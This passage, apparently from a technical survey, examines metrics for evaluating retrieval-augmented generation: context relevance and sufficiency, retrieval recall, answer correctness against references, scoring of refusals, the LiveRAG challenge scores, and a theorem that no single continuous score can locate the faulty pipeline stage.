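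If the retriever returns ten sentences of the travel policy and one of them gives the nightly limit, $CR = 1/10 = 0.1$. Cutting the passage to two sentences, including the one with the limit, raises the score to 0.5, even though the generator gains no information.

The ratio can be higher for a context that answers only part of the question. Suppose the employee also asks who can approve a more expensive hotel. A context with only the sentence that gives the limit scores 1/1 = 1, but doesn't answer the second part. A context of twenty sentences that answers both parts, each in one sentence, scores 2/20 = 0.1.

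The original prompt makes the first of these scores uncertain. It instructs the model to return "Insufficient Information" if it finds no relevant sentences or if the context seems unable to answer the question. A model that applies the second condition would extract nothing from the one-sentence context, and the score would presumably fall from 1 to 0. The ratio, which otherwise measures only focus, would then also depend on whether the context contains enough information.

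Es and colleagues tested this metric by adding related but less useful sentences to the context, mostly from Wikipedia pages that linked to the original page. Ragas's choice of the more relevant context matched the human choice in 70% of cases, the lowest of its three results. ChatGPT often had trouble picking out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts.

The current version, described in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, rates the whole context instead of counting sentences. A model rates the context twice, using a different prompt each time, as not relevant (0), partially relevant (1) or completely relevant (2). The program halves each rating and averages the results, so ratings of 2 and 1 give $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. According to the documentation, the change improves reliability and reduces computation while keeping the metric's core objective.

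The objective has also changed, because the current scale has no explicit penalty for surplus text. The ten-sentence policy passage, which scored 0.1 under the old formula, could easily receive two ratings of 2 and score 1. In the documentation's example, one passage gives Einstein's date of birth and another gives the place, and the context earns full marks because together they answer the whole question. The current version is closer to a test of whether the context contains enough to answer the question. Its scores are not comparable with those from 2023, although both are called context relevance.

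### Relevant but insufficient context

A context is sufficient if it contains enough to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) borrows the distinction between relevance and sufficiency from the law of evidence. There, a single exhibit is relevant if it has some bearing on a disputed fact, while the whole record is sufficient if it allows a reasonable person to reach the finding. Adding up the relevance of the exhibits does not show whether the record is sufficient.

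Annotators often apply a loose standard of relevance. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) instructs annotators to mark evidence as relevant to a factual claim if it is on the same topic, even if it is not enough to decide whether the claim is true.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there exists an answer $A'$ that is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The context must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

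The definition does not require $A'$ to be true. The old travel policy is sufficient for the question about the hotel limit, because it supports the answer "150 euros". Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that a system can check sufficiency while it is running, without a reference answer. Context recall, a related Ragas metric, does need a reference answer, because it is the share of claims in that answer that the context supports, as *RESIN* explains. With "180 euros" as the reference, the old policy has a context recall of 0 despite being sufficient.

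Joren and colleagues applied the definition at scale by using Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then sorted questions from three datasets by whether the context was sufficient, and examined how leading models of 2024 answered them. The larger models answered well when the context was sufficient, though their mistakes were more often wrong answers than refusals. They also often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient and they should have declined. Retrieval itself seemed to make models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

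The models also answered correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from what the models had learned in training. In other cases, a model guessed a yes-or-no question correctly or used its own knowledge to fill a gap between two retrieved facts. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label together with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

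### Detecting the gap before the generator answers

A retriever returns the closest passages, however poor, without indicating whether the collection contains the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested whether generators detect when the answer is missing. They told twelve open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Half of the 600 test cases had sufficient evidence. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases. The smallest model did worst, but larger models were not always better. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 48.7%. Some of the more cautious models also refused to answer many of the sufficient cases, up to 29.7%. The study did not run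 this test on frontier models, so the figures describe only small and medium-sized open generators.

Chen and colleagues then looked for a way to judge the evidence before the generator runs. One of their examples is the question "When was Parasite's director born?" The first document names Bong Joon-ho as the director, the second gives his year of birth, and the third reports that the film won an award. The first two are enough to answer the question, but only together. If the third replaces the second, both documents are still about the right film, but neither gives the director's year of birth.

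Their benchmark contains many such pairs, one sufficient and one insufficient. Building it was difficult because a detector can exploit accidental differences between the two sides. In one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance). When people wrote unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, the same count scored 0.573. A test that uses unrelated questions therefore measures topic matching more than sufficiency.

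The RINSE detector adds three signals. The first checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, the second checks whether any passage contains an apparent answer, and the third uses the internal state of a small language model that has read the passages together. Across six datasets, RINSE gave the sufficient side of a pair the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 78.4% for a frontier model given the prompt of Joren and colleagues.

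RINSE's lead over the frontier model may partly reflect the scoring. The frontier model was limited to yes-or-no labels, so it gave both items in a pair the same label in 26 to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success. RINSE produces a graded score, which avoids most ties. On passages returned by real retrievers, the lead was smaller, with RINSE at 0.813 and the frontier model at 0.800.

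Ragas context relevance scored 0.551 in the same comparison, barely above chance. This is weak evidence that relevance and sufficiency are different, because Chen and colleagues ran the metric on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. A prompt written to test sufficiency directly did no better on that model, at 0.540.

The trade-off that Joren and colleagues found persists with a better detector. When RINSE decided whether to call the twelve generators, the average share of insufficient cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

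### Better retrieval scores without better answers

Developers usually tune a retriever with ranking measures that predate RAG. The most common is recall at $k$. If $G$ is the set of documents that annotators marked as relevant and $R_k$ is the set of the first $k$ results, then

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|G \cap R_k|}{|G|}$$

Returning one more result can raise this number or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because the formula does not count irrelevant results, even though they are added to the generator's prompt. Context precision, a Ragas metric that is higher when the retriever ranks useful passages first, has a similar limitation. Rehman and colleagues point out that passages ranked below the last useful one do not affect it. If the only useful passages are the first two, the score is 1 whether the retriever returns two passages or twenty.

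Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what happens when a system retrieves more. The study used 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and varied the number of retrieved chunks from two to five. Hit@k, a simpler relative of recall, is the share of questions for which at least one chunk came from the right paragraph. F1 measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and the reference answer. The figures are averages over several chunk sizes:

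| Chunks retrieved | Hit@k | Answer text in the context | F1 | Prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.426 | 470 |

With every added chunk, the retriever found the right paragraph more often, and the text passed to the generator contained the correct answer more often. The generated answers improved up to three chunks and then became worse. Tuning the system by Hit@k would have selected the setting with the worst generated answers.

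Muthyam suggests that the additional text diluted the generator's attention, but truncation, which Muthyam also mentions, is a simpler possible explanation. The generator, FLAN-T5-base, is a small model, and the program cut off its input at 512 tokens. The prompt placed the question after the passages, so if the program cut from the end, as such software normally does, long prompts would have lost part of the question. With chunks of 140 tokens, F1 was 0.322 for four chunks but 0.524 for five, which is hard to explain if each extra chunk is simply a further distraction. The study shows clearly that retrieval scores and answer quality can move in opposite directions. It is much weaker evidence that additional text would also worsen the answers of a current model with a long context window.

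Relevant text can also be lost between the retriever and the generator. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) studied systems limited to a small context, in this case 160 tokens. Recall counts the documents that the retriever found, but the generator reads only what the program packs into the prompt. Among questions for which the retriever had found every needed document, the packed context lacked the answer text in 27% of cases, although in some of these it contained the answer in other words. Average F1 for these perfect-recall questions was 0.61 when the packed context contained the answer text and 0.20 when it did not.

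Answers may also stay good when retrieval gets worse. *ANN Search* (2026) lowered the recall of the vector search, meaning the share of the truly closest passages that a faster, approximate search still finds. As recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, BERTScore, a measure of answer quality, changed by at most 1.2% on three question sets. The replacement passages may have been nearly as useful as the missing ones, or the generator may not have needed the missing ones. BERTScore measures the general similarity of two texts, so it could also have missed a wrong date or figure.

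Retrieval scores still give some indication of answer quality. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) reports rank correlations between retrieval measures and response quality that mostly lie between 0.25 and 0.6. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent link on tasks that call for long answers drawn from many documents, where annotators had listed the facts a good answer should contain. Measures of how many of these facts the retrieved documents covered together predicted how many appeared in the final answer better than measures that judge each document's relevance separately. The link was weaker in systems that search repeatedly, because the generator can rewrite its queries to make up for a poor retriever. Coverage, like sufficiency, describes the whole set of passages. A document that only repeats another does not increase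 coverage, but recall counts both if annotators marked both as relevant.

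## Correctness, and how it combines with faithfulness and relevance

An answer is correct if it is accurate, meaning that its claims are true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the question requires. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each condition failing without the other. When asked what sentences a court gave to two defendants, the paper's system replied that M. Cooper got four years, which was accurate but incomplete because it omitted Y. Nelson's three years. When asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more, the system named the right company but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million. That answer was complete, but one of its claims was false.

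### Counting matching claims

Evaluators often estimate both properties by comparing the claims in the answer with those in a reference answer. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call a claim a true positive (TP) if it appears in both texts, a false positive (FP) if only the answer contains it, and a false negative (FN) if only the reference does. Three scores follow from the counts:

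$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F1 = \frac{TP}{TP+\frac{1}{2}(FP+FN)}$$

Precision falls when the answer adds claims, and recall falls when it omits them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower value. Benchmarks that report word-overlap F1 apply the same formula to words.

Suppose an employee asks for the hotel limit and the rules that go with it. The reference answer has four claims, the system's answer has five, and three match:

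| Claim | In the reference | In the answer | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 180 euros per night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The limit includes breakfast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| City tax is extra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager must approve a more expensive hotel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff book hotels through the travel desk | No | Yes | Yes |
| The limit is 250 euros in capital cities | No | Yes | No |

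Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 3/(3 + 1.5) = 0.67. Four of the answer's five claims are true, so its accuracy is 0.80. Precision is lower because the true sentence about the travel desk counts against it, just as the invented limit for capital cities does.

F1 also doesn't show which kind of fault an answer has. An answer with only the first two claims would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50, and its F1 would again be 0.67, so F1 alone cannot distinguish a short, reliable answer from a longer one with an invented rule.

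Ispas and colleagues use recall alone for correctness, because the people who labelled their data had ignored additional information. In their example, a model asked which country Einstein was born in also gives Germany's population. Recall does not penalise this harmless addition, but it does not penalise invented claims either.

Ragas calls its claim-level F1 metric "answer correctness". *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) compared it with human ratings of answers to 100 questions about books and films. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.67 for books and 0.78 for films, compared with 0.15 and 0.41 for Ragas answer relevance. On 50 harder questions about Italian asset management, the correlation was 0.53 for answer correctness and 0.23 for answer relevance.

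The comparison favours the metric that uses a reference, because the annotators also saw the reference. Their five-point scale combined correctness with relevance. The lowest grade was for answers that were "totally incorrect or irrelevant", and the highest required an answer to be both completely correct and fully relevant. The correlations therefore show which metric best predicts a general impression of quality, but give little indication of how well either metric measures what it is meant to measure.

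### References that are outdated, partial or wrong

A high correctness score shows that the answer agrees with the reference, which may be wrong. If the reference still gives the old hotel limit of 150 euros, "150 euros" scores 1 and the current limit, "180 euros", scores 0.

Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, had this problem with a test of 100 questions about an invented company's documents, tasks and chat messages. They wrote 80 questions for the current version of the data and kept 20 from earlier versions, half of which referred to things that no longer existed. Their best system scored 86.25% on the new questions, but its overall score of 74.5% implies only 27.5% on the old ones. A system that correctly reported the information as missing would have scored zero wherever the scoring rules still required the old answer, so Gupta and colleagues reported the two groups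 separately.

Reference answers can also inherit errors from the documents. The LiveRAG Challenge, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, used a program to generate questions and reference answers from web pages. *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about whether going barefoot outdoors reduces inflammation. The reference answer is yes, and it recommends that patients play barefoot in their yards for 15 to 20 minutes a day. A sceptical answer would lose marks for contradicting this reference, regardless of the medical evidence. Correctness here means agreement with a web page, so it is close to faithfulness.

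Even when the reference is right, the people or programs that compare answers with it make mistakes. Ispas and colleagues reviewed 400 answers that students had labelled correct or incorrect. They found that some answers labelled correct contained completely different information from the reference.

### Why the context cannot reveal a false source

Without any reference, a metric can use only the question, the context and the answer, so it cannot detect a false source. Suppose assistants at two companies receive the same question, retrieve the same passage giving a limit of 150 euros, and answer "150 euros". The passage is current at the first company but out of date at the second, so only the first answer is true. As with reliance, the metric must give both answers the same score because the texts are identical.

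A better judge helps only if it has outside information. A language model may have learned Einstein's date of birth in training and can then detect that a passage has it wrong. What the model learned serves as the reference, but it is unlikely to include one company's hotel limit. The context may also contain a warning sign, such as an old date or a conflicting passage, but the evaluator still has to find out whether a newer version exists or which passage is right.

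Some evaluations nevertheless use "correctness" to mean agreement with the context. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), a judge receives the three texts and gives each answer one score for groundedness and another for correctness "relative to the provided context". With the old hotel policy as context, "150 euros" should get full marks on both.

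A false source can easily produce a well-supported answer, as one journalist's experiment shows. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he placed himself first. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a day later Google's AI-generated search summary listed him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively and cited his victory. The answer addressed the question and followed from its source, so it would have scored high on both relevance and faithfulness.

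### Scoring "I don't know"

A refusal makes no factual claim about the subject, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate, but most correctness metrics count it as an error. For example, the judge prompt in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) counts a response as incorrect if it "says it doesn't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while a refusal scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as either right or wrong. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because a system whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*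 (2026) presents the same argument in *Nature*.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, tell the model what it is, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A refusal still scores 0, and the expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, to three commercial RAG products. They asked each product 1,000 factual questions three times, but did not tell it about the penalty:

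| Product | Correct | Refused | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Gemini had the most correct answers, but OpenAI scored higher once wrong answers carried a penalty. The difference between the two narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both measures, employs Do Rosario and colleagues.

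A second rule in the penalised score concerns support. The documents did not contain the answer to 18 of the questions, and Do Rosario and colleagues deducted 4 points for any answer to these, even a correct one. Gemini answered them in 53 of its 54 trials and was right in 33. Without this rule, each of those 33 answers would have scored 5 points more, and Gemini's average would have been 0.848 instead of 0.793. OpenAI's would have been 0.872, so it would still have ranked higher. Penalising unsupported answers makes sense for a product that should answer from its documents, but a low score can then mean either that the product was wrong or that it was right without support.

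Gupta and colleagues instead give a refusal full marks when the data do not contain the answer. As a result, a model with no access to the company's data scored 100% on the 20 unanswerable questions. Its overall correctness was 22.5%, and refusals accounted for 20 of those 22.5 points.

Whether a refusal is right also depends on which part of the system is being evaluated. If the retriever returns only the parking rules, the generator is right to decline to give the hotel limit, but the system as a whole has failed if the travel policy was in the collection. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting refusals separately for questions that the collection can and cannot answer.

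### How the LiveRAG Challenge scored correctness

LiveRAG combined several of these choices in one published score. In May 2025, each of 25 teams answered 500 questions within two hours. They searched the same 15 million web documents and used the same generator. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored every answer for correctness and faithfulness.

The correctness score has two components. The judge first splits the reference answer and the system's answer into claims, and grades each claim as direct, useful or useless for answering the question. Coverage measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. If $D_r$ and $U_r$ are the direct and useful claims in the reference, the coverage of answer $a$ is

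$$\text{Cov} = 0.7\sum_{c \in D_r}\frac{\text{NLI}(a,c)}{|D_r|} + 0.3\sum_{c \in U_r}\frac{\text{NLI}(a,c)}{|U_r|}$$

where $\text{NLI}(a,c)$ is 1 if the answer entails the claim, 0 if it does neither, and −1 if it contradicts the claim. If the reference has no useful claims, the direct claims get the full weight.

Relatedness concerns the claims in the system's answer. If $D_a$ are its direct claims and $I_a$ its useless ones,

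$$\text{Rel} = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_a|+|I_a|}$$

The correctness score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, rescaled to run from −1 to 2. Relatedness measures answer relevance, so the correctness score already includes relevance.

Suppose a question asks for the hotel limit and who can approve a more expensive hotel, and the reference consists of these two facts. One system gives both facts and adds two true but useless claims about parking. Its coverage is 1, its relatedness is 2/4, and their harmonic mean is 0.67. Another system gives only the limit, so its coverage is 0.5, its relatedness is 1, and the harmonic mean is also 0.67. Both answers are accurate, but the first is partly irrelevant and the second is incomplete.

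Some false claims do not lower the score. If a third system gives both facts and adds that the limit is 250 euros in capital cities, the judge could grade the invented rule as direct because it concerns the hotel limit. Coverage considers only the claims in the reference, so both components equal 1 as long as the judge finds no contradiction. Precision against the reference would fall to 2/3. The formula can also be undefined for the simplest kind of wrong answer. The answer "200 euros" contradicts the only claim in the reference "180 euros", so its coverage is −1, while its relatedness is 1. The harmonic mean then requires division by zero, and the challenge report gives no rule for this case.

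The organisers based the faithfulness score on Ragas but allowed negative values. A claim scores 1 if a retrieved passage entails it, 0 if the passages are neutral and −1 if they contradict it, and the answer's score is the average over its claims. An answer with one supported, one unmentioned and one contradicted claim scores 0, compared with 1/3 under Ragas. With several passages, each claim gets its best result, so it scores −1 only if every passage contradicts it.

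Two teams nevertheless averaged −0.91 and −0.99, which is hard to explain with this formula. *RAGentA* (2025), which describes one entry, uses a different scale that gives −1 to an answer with no support at all. The published results would be easier to explain if the organisers' judge had also given such answers −1.

The two scores often ranked teams differently. In the second session, the team AugmentRAG-TUD had the lowest correctness of 13 teams (0.53) but the second-highest faithfulness (0.656, just behind the winner). In the first session, Ped100X ranked third of 12 on correctness but scored only 0.04 on faithfulness. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published tables, was 0.39 in the first session and 0.46 in the second. *RAGentA* reports a similar difference within one system, whose added steps raised faithfulness from 0.64 to 0.70 but correctness only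 from 0.826 to 0.835.

Annotators also graded the 13 leading teams by hand, marking coverage and relatedness separately. Across the teams, the automatic correctness score correlated at 0.82 with coverage and 0.60 with relatedness. Most teams did very well on relatedness, so there was less variation for the score to match.

### Scores for the four hotel answers

The hotel example is simple enough to score by hand. The context is the old policy with a limit of 150 euros, the question asks only for the nightly limit, and the reference answer is "180 euros". Perfect judges would give these scores:

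| Answer | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "150 euros" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "180 euros" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "200 euros" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Staff book hotels through the travel desk" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last answer is accurate, but it scores 0 for correctness because it contains nothing from the reference.

The answers "150 euros" and "180 euros" have the same average but opposite faults. "150 euros" is supported by the document but wrong, so the company should replace the document. The generator ignored the document when it answered "180 euros", which is right but unsupported. If a developer then made the generator keep strictly to its context, it would answer "150 euros" instead. The average would stay at 0.67, but the employee would now get a wrong answer instead of a right one.

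An evaluator without a reference answer can score only faithfulness and relevance. The average of those two scores is 1 for "150 euros" and 0.5 for "180 euros", so the wrong answer scores higher.

### The one combination that logic rules out

Faithfulness and accuracy are not completely independent. If the claims that an answer uses from the context are true, and the answer follows from them, then the answer's claims are true as well, because a valid inference cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A context can be true or false, an answer can be faithful or not, and it can be accurate or not, which gives eight combinations. Only one is impossible:

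| Context | Faithful | Accurate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | The current policy gives 180 euros, and the system answers "180 euros" |
| True | Yes | No | Impossible |
| True | No | Yes | The passage has only the booking rule, and the generator recalls "180 euros" |
| True | No | No | The current policy gives 180 euros, and the system answers "200 euros" |
| False | Yes | Yes | The old policy gives 150 euros, and the system answers "less than 200 euros" |
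| False | Yes | No | The old policy gives 150 euros, and the system answers "150 euros" |
| False | No | Yes | The old policy gives 150 euros, and the generator recalls "180 euros" |
| False | No | No | The old policy gives 150 euros, and the system answers "200 euros" |

The fifth row is possible because false premises can have true consequences. A limit of 150 euros implies a limit below 200, and the real limit of 180 euros is also below 200.

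Several of these combinations have occurred in Google's search summaries. Someone asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to The Star's article, the summary stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him. This matches the fourth row. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same failure in general terms, as a system that retrieves perfect evidence but does not use it. The hot-dog championship belongs in the sixth row.

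Another summary said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although the museum opened in 1986. One of the summary's sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. The context was therefore partly false, and the summary followed from the false part.

The link holds only for accuracy. A faithful answer based on true documents can still be incomplete or irrelevant, and so incorrect. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the system was asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes and answered that a court had found Harris guilty of homicide and imposed a life sentence. The answer was true and came from the documents, but it left out that she had tampered with the brakes of her business partner's car.

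It also requires the answer to follow strictly from the context, but a lenient judge may accept an answer that does not. Leung and colleagues' system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system concluded that the company had raised nothing. A judge that accepted this inference could give a high faithfulness score to a false answer based on true documents. A wrong answer with a high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to check the documents, but the judge may also have made a mistake.

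### How often right answers lack support

The AI startup Oumi provided the largest set of figures on correctness and support together. At the request of The New York Times, it ran 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA through Google's search engine and checked the AI-generated summaries. It ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of summaries with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct summaries that their cited sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

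In its own account, Oumi also reports that 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported. The October percentages imply that the figure for Gemini 2 was about 54%. A correctness score alone would show that the product had improved, even though users who wanted to check an answer against its sources were worse off.

The 56% can include right answers that had support, because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim in the summary. A summary that gave the right year, cited a page confirming it and added one unsupported detail would count as correct but not fully supported. Counted by claim, 67% had support. Oumi also compared each summary only with the text fragments that Google cited, and could not know what other text the model had received. Oumi sells tools for building models, and used one of its own to check support.

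Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not represent real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google had made. This suggests that reference errors have little effect on the accuracy figure. The corrected version contains the same kind of question, so the comparison does not address the objection about real searches.

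Do Rosario and colleagues included 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents, which gives a more direct measure of unsupported correct answers. The three products answered in 74 of 162 trials, and 45 of those answers (61%) were correct. The questions were about public facts, which a generator may well have learned in training. If the products answered as readily when used on a company's private documents, they would probably make far more errors, though the study did not test this.

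On scientific questions, frontier models' answers matched the reference answers more closely, which *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* attributes to the models' memory rather than the retrieved documents. The technical documentation study also found that the configuration with the highest F1 was not necessarily the best grounded.

Supported but wrong answers are harder to count, because an evaluator has to find out whether the sources are true. In Oumi's test, 9% of the Gemini 3 summaries had the wrong answer, so at most 9% can have been both wrong and fully supported. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, about 2% of answers to questions the documents covered were wrong. Nearly all the wrong answers from the two products that report their sources came with sources attached, but an attached source may not support the answer. Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the documents from their classification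 of errors, so it has no category for "150 euros".

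## The argument that one score cannot locate a fault

In the hotel example, "150 euros" and "180 euros" have the same average score but opposite faults. Giving faithfulness more weight would separate these two answers, but a theorem in Guo's thesis shows that any continuous formula will give the same score to some systems with different strengths and weaknesses.

### The theorem and a short proof

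Guo describes a RAG system as a pipeline of $k$ stages, such as retrieval, re-ranking and generation. Stage $i$ has a quality $z_i$ between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. The pipeline's state is the list of these qualities, $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_k)$, a point in a $k$-dimensional cube. If the only stages are retrieval and generation, the cube is a square with retrieval quality along one side and generation quality along the other.

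A metric $M$ gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Guo calls the metric diagnostically complete if equal scores imply equal qualities at every stage:

$$M(z) = M(z') \;\Rightarrow\; z_i = z'_i \text{ for every } i$$

If a metric is diagnostically complete, an engineer can in principle work back from its score to the quality of each stage. According to the theorem, no continuous metric is diagnostically complete for a pipeline with two or more stages. A metric is continuous if a small enough change in the stages changes the score only slightly.

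Guo's proof uses an advanced result about dimension, but the two-stage case needs only the fact that a continuous quantity cannot get from one value to another without passing through the values between them. Suppose a continuous and complete metric existed for two stages.

1. Its lowest and highest scores must differ, or every state would have the same score. Choose a state $p$ whose score $c$ lies strictly between them.
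2. Remove $p$ from the square. The rest of the square is still in one piece, so a path leads from the lowest-scoring state to the highest-scoring one without passing through $p$.
3. Along this path the score rises from below $c$ to above $c$, so at some point it equals $c$.
4. The state at that point differs from $p$ but has the same score, so the metric is not complete.

The proof fails for a single stage because removing an interior point from an interval leaves no path from one side of the point to the other. For three or more stages, the same argument applies to two of the qualities with the rest held fixed.

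Jacob Lüroth proved in 1878 that no continuous one-to-one matching exists between a line and a space of two or more dimensions. Guo's contribution is to apply this kind of result to pipeline evaluation.

### States that share a score

If the score is the average of retrieval quality $z_1$ and generation quality $z_2$, a pipeline with good retrieval and poor generation, (0.9, 0.5), scores 0.7, and so does one with poor retrieval and good generation, (0.5, 0.9). Every state on the line $z_1 + z_2 = 1.4$, from (0.4, 1) to (1, 0.4), has this score.

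Unequal weights change which states tie, but different states can still get the same score. If retrieval counts for three quarters of the score, (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.80 and (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.60, but (0.9, 0.5) now ties with (0.8, 0.8).

The second part of Guo's theorem states that with $k$ stages, a level set, which is the set of states with a given score, has dimension at least $k-1$. This is the dimension of a curve for two stages and of a surface for three. The states scoring exactly 0.7, for example, form a barrier between those that score less and those that score more, since every path from one group to the other must cross them. In a square, a few isolated points cannot form a barrier because a path can go around them. In a three-dimensional cube, a path can also go around a curve, so the barrier must have at least the dimension of a surface. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cantor manifold*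 gives the general theorem for a ball, which also covers the cube because one can be deformed continuously into the other.

Guo's proof of this part assumes that the score never falls when a stage improves, and that its rate of change is nonzero almost everywhere. The second assumption does not follow from the first. For example, a score that stops rising at 0.9 never falls, but its rate of change is zero over a whole region. The barrier argument requires only continuity, so the conclusion holds more widely than Guo's proof shows. The lowest and highest possible scores are exceptions, because no state scores below the lowest or above the highest. An average of exactly 1, for instance, means that every stage is perfect.

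The number of possible explanations for a score grows quickly with the number of stages. These are the combinations of stage qualities whose average is exactly 0.7:

| Stages | Qualities in steps of 0.1 | Qualities in steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 61 |
| 3 | 55 | 4,186 |
| 5 | 3,526 | About 21 million |

Guo exaggerates the practical difficulty by calling these combinations distinct failure diagnoses. Someone repairing a pipeline would work on the generator whether the pipeline's state was (0.90, 0.50) or (0.89, 0.51).

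Guo's running example is a compliance assistant with five stages and a Ragas score of 0.82. If that score were the average of the five stage qualities, one stage could be as low as 0.10 while the other four were perfect. With only two stages and the same average, each stage would have to score at least 0.64.

Every continuous score of two stages has at least one value that is compatible with any quality from 0 to 1 at one of the stages. This follows from a theorem in *Chessboard and Level Sets of Continuous Functions* (Dybowski and Górka, 2024). For the plain average, that value is 0.5, which can come from any pair of qualities on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If retrieval counts for three quarters of the score, every value from 0.25 to 0.75 is compatible with any quality of generation. *Lebesgue Covering Theorem and Level Sets of Continuous Functions* (Dybowski, 2026) shows that the values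 with this property for a given stage, if there are any, form a single point or an unbroken interval.

### Finding the faulty stage without a full diagnosis

Diagnostic completeness is a stricter standard than most repairs require. It demands the exact quality of every stage, while an engineer may only want to know which stage is worse. One continuous number can answer that question for two stages:

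$$D = \frac{1 + z_1 - z_2}{2}$$

The state (0.9, 0.5) gives $D = 0.7$, and (0.5, 0.9) gives $D = 0.3$. A value above 0.5 means generation is the weaker stage, and a value below 0.5 means retrieval is. The theorem still applies because $D$ does not determine the two qualities. A good pipeline at (0.9, 0.9) and a poor one at (0.2, 0.2) both give 0.5.

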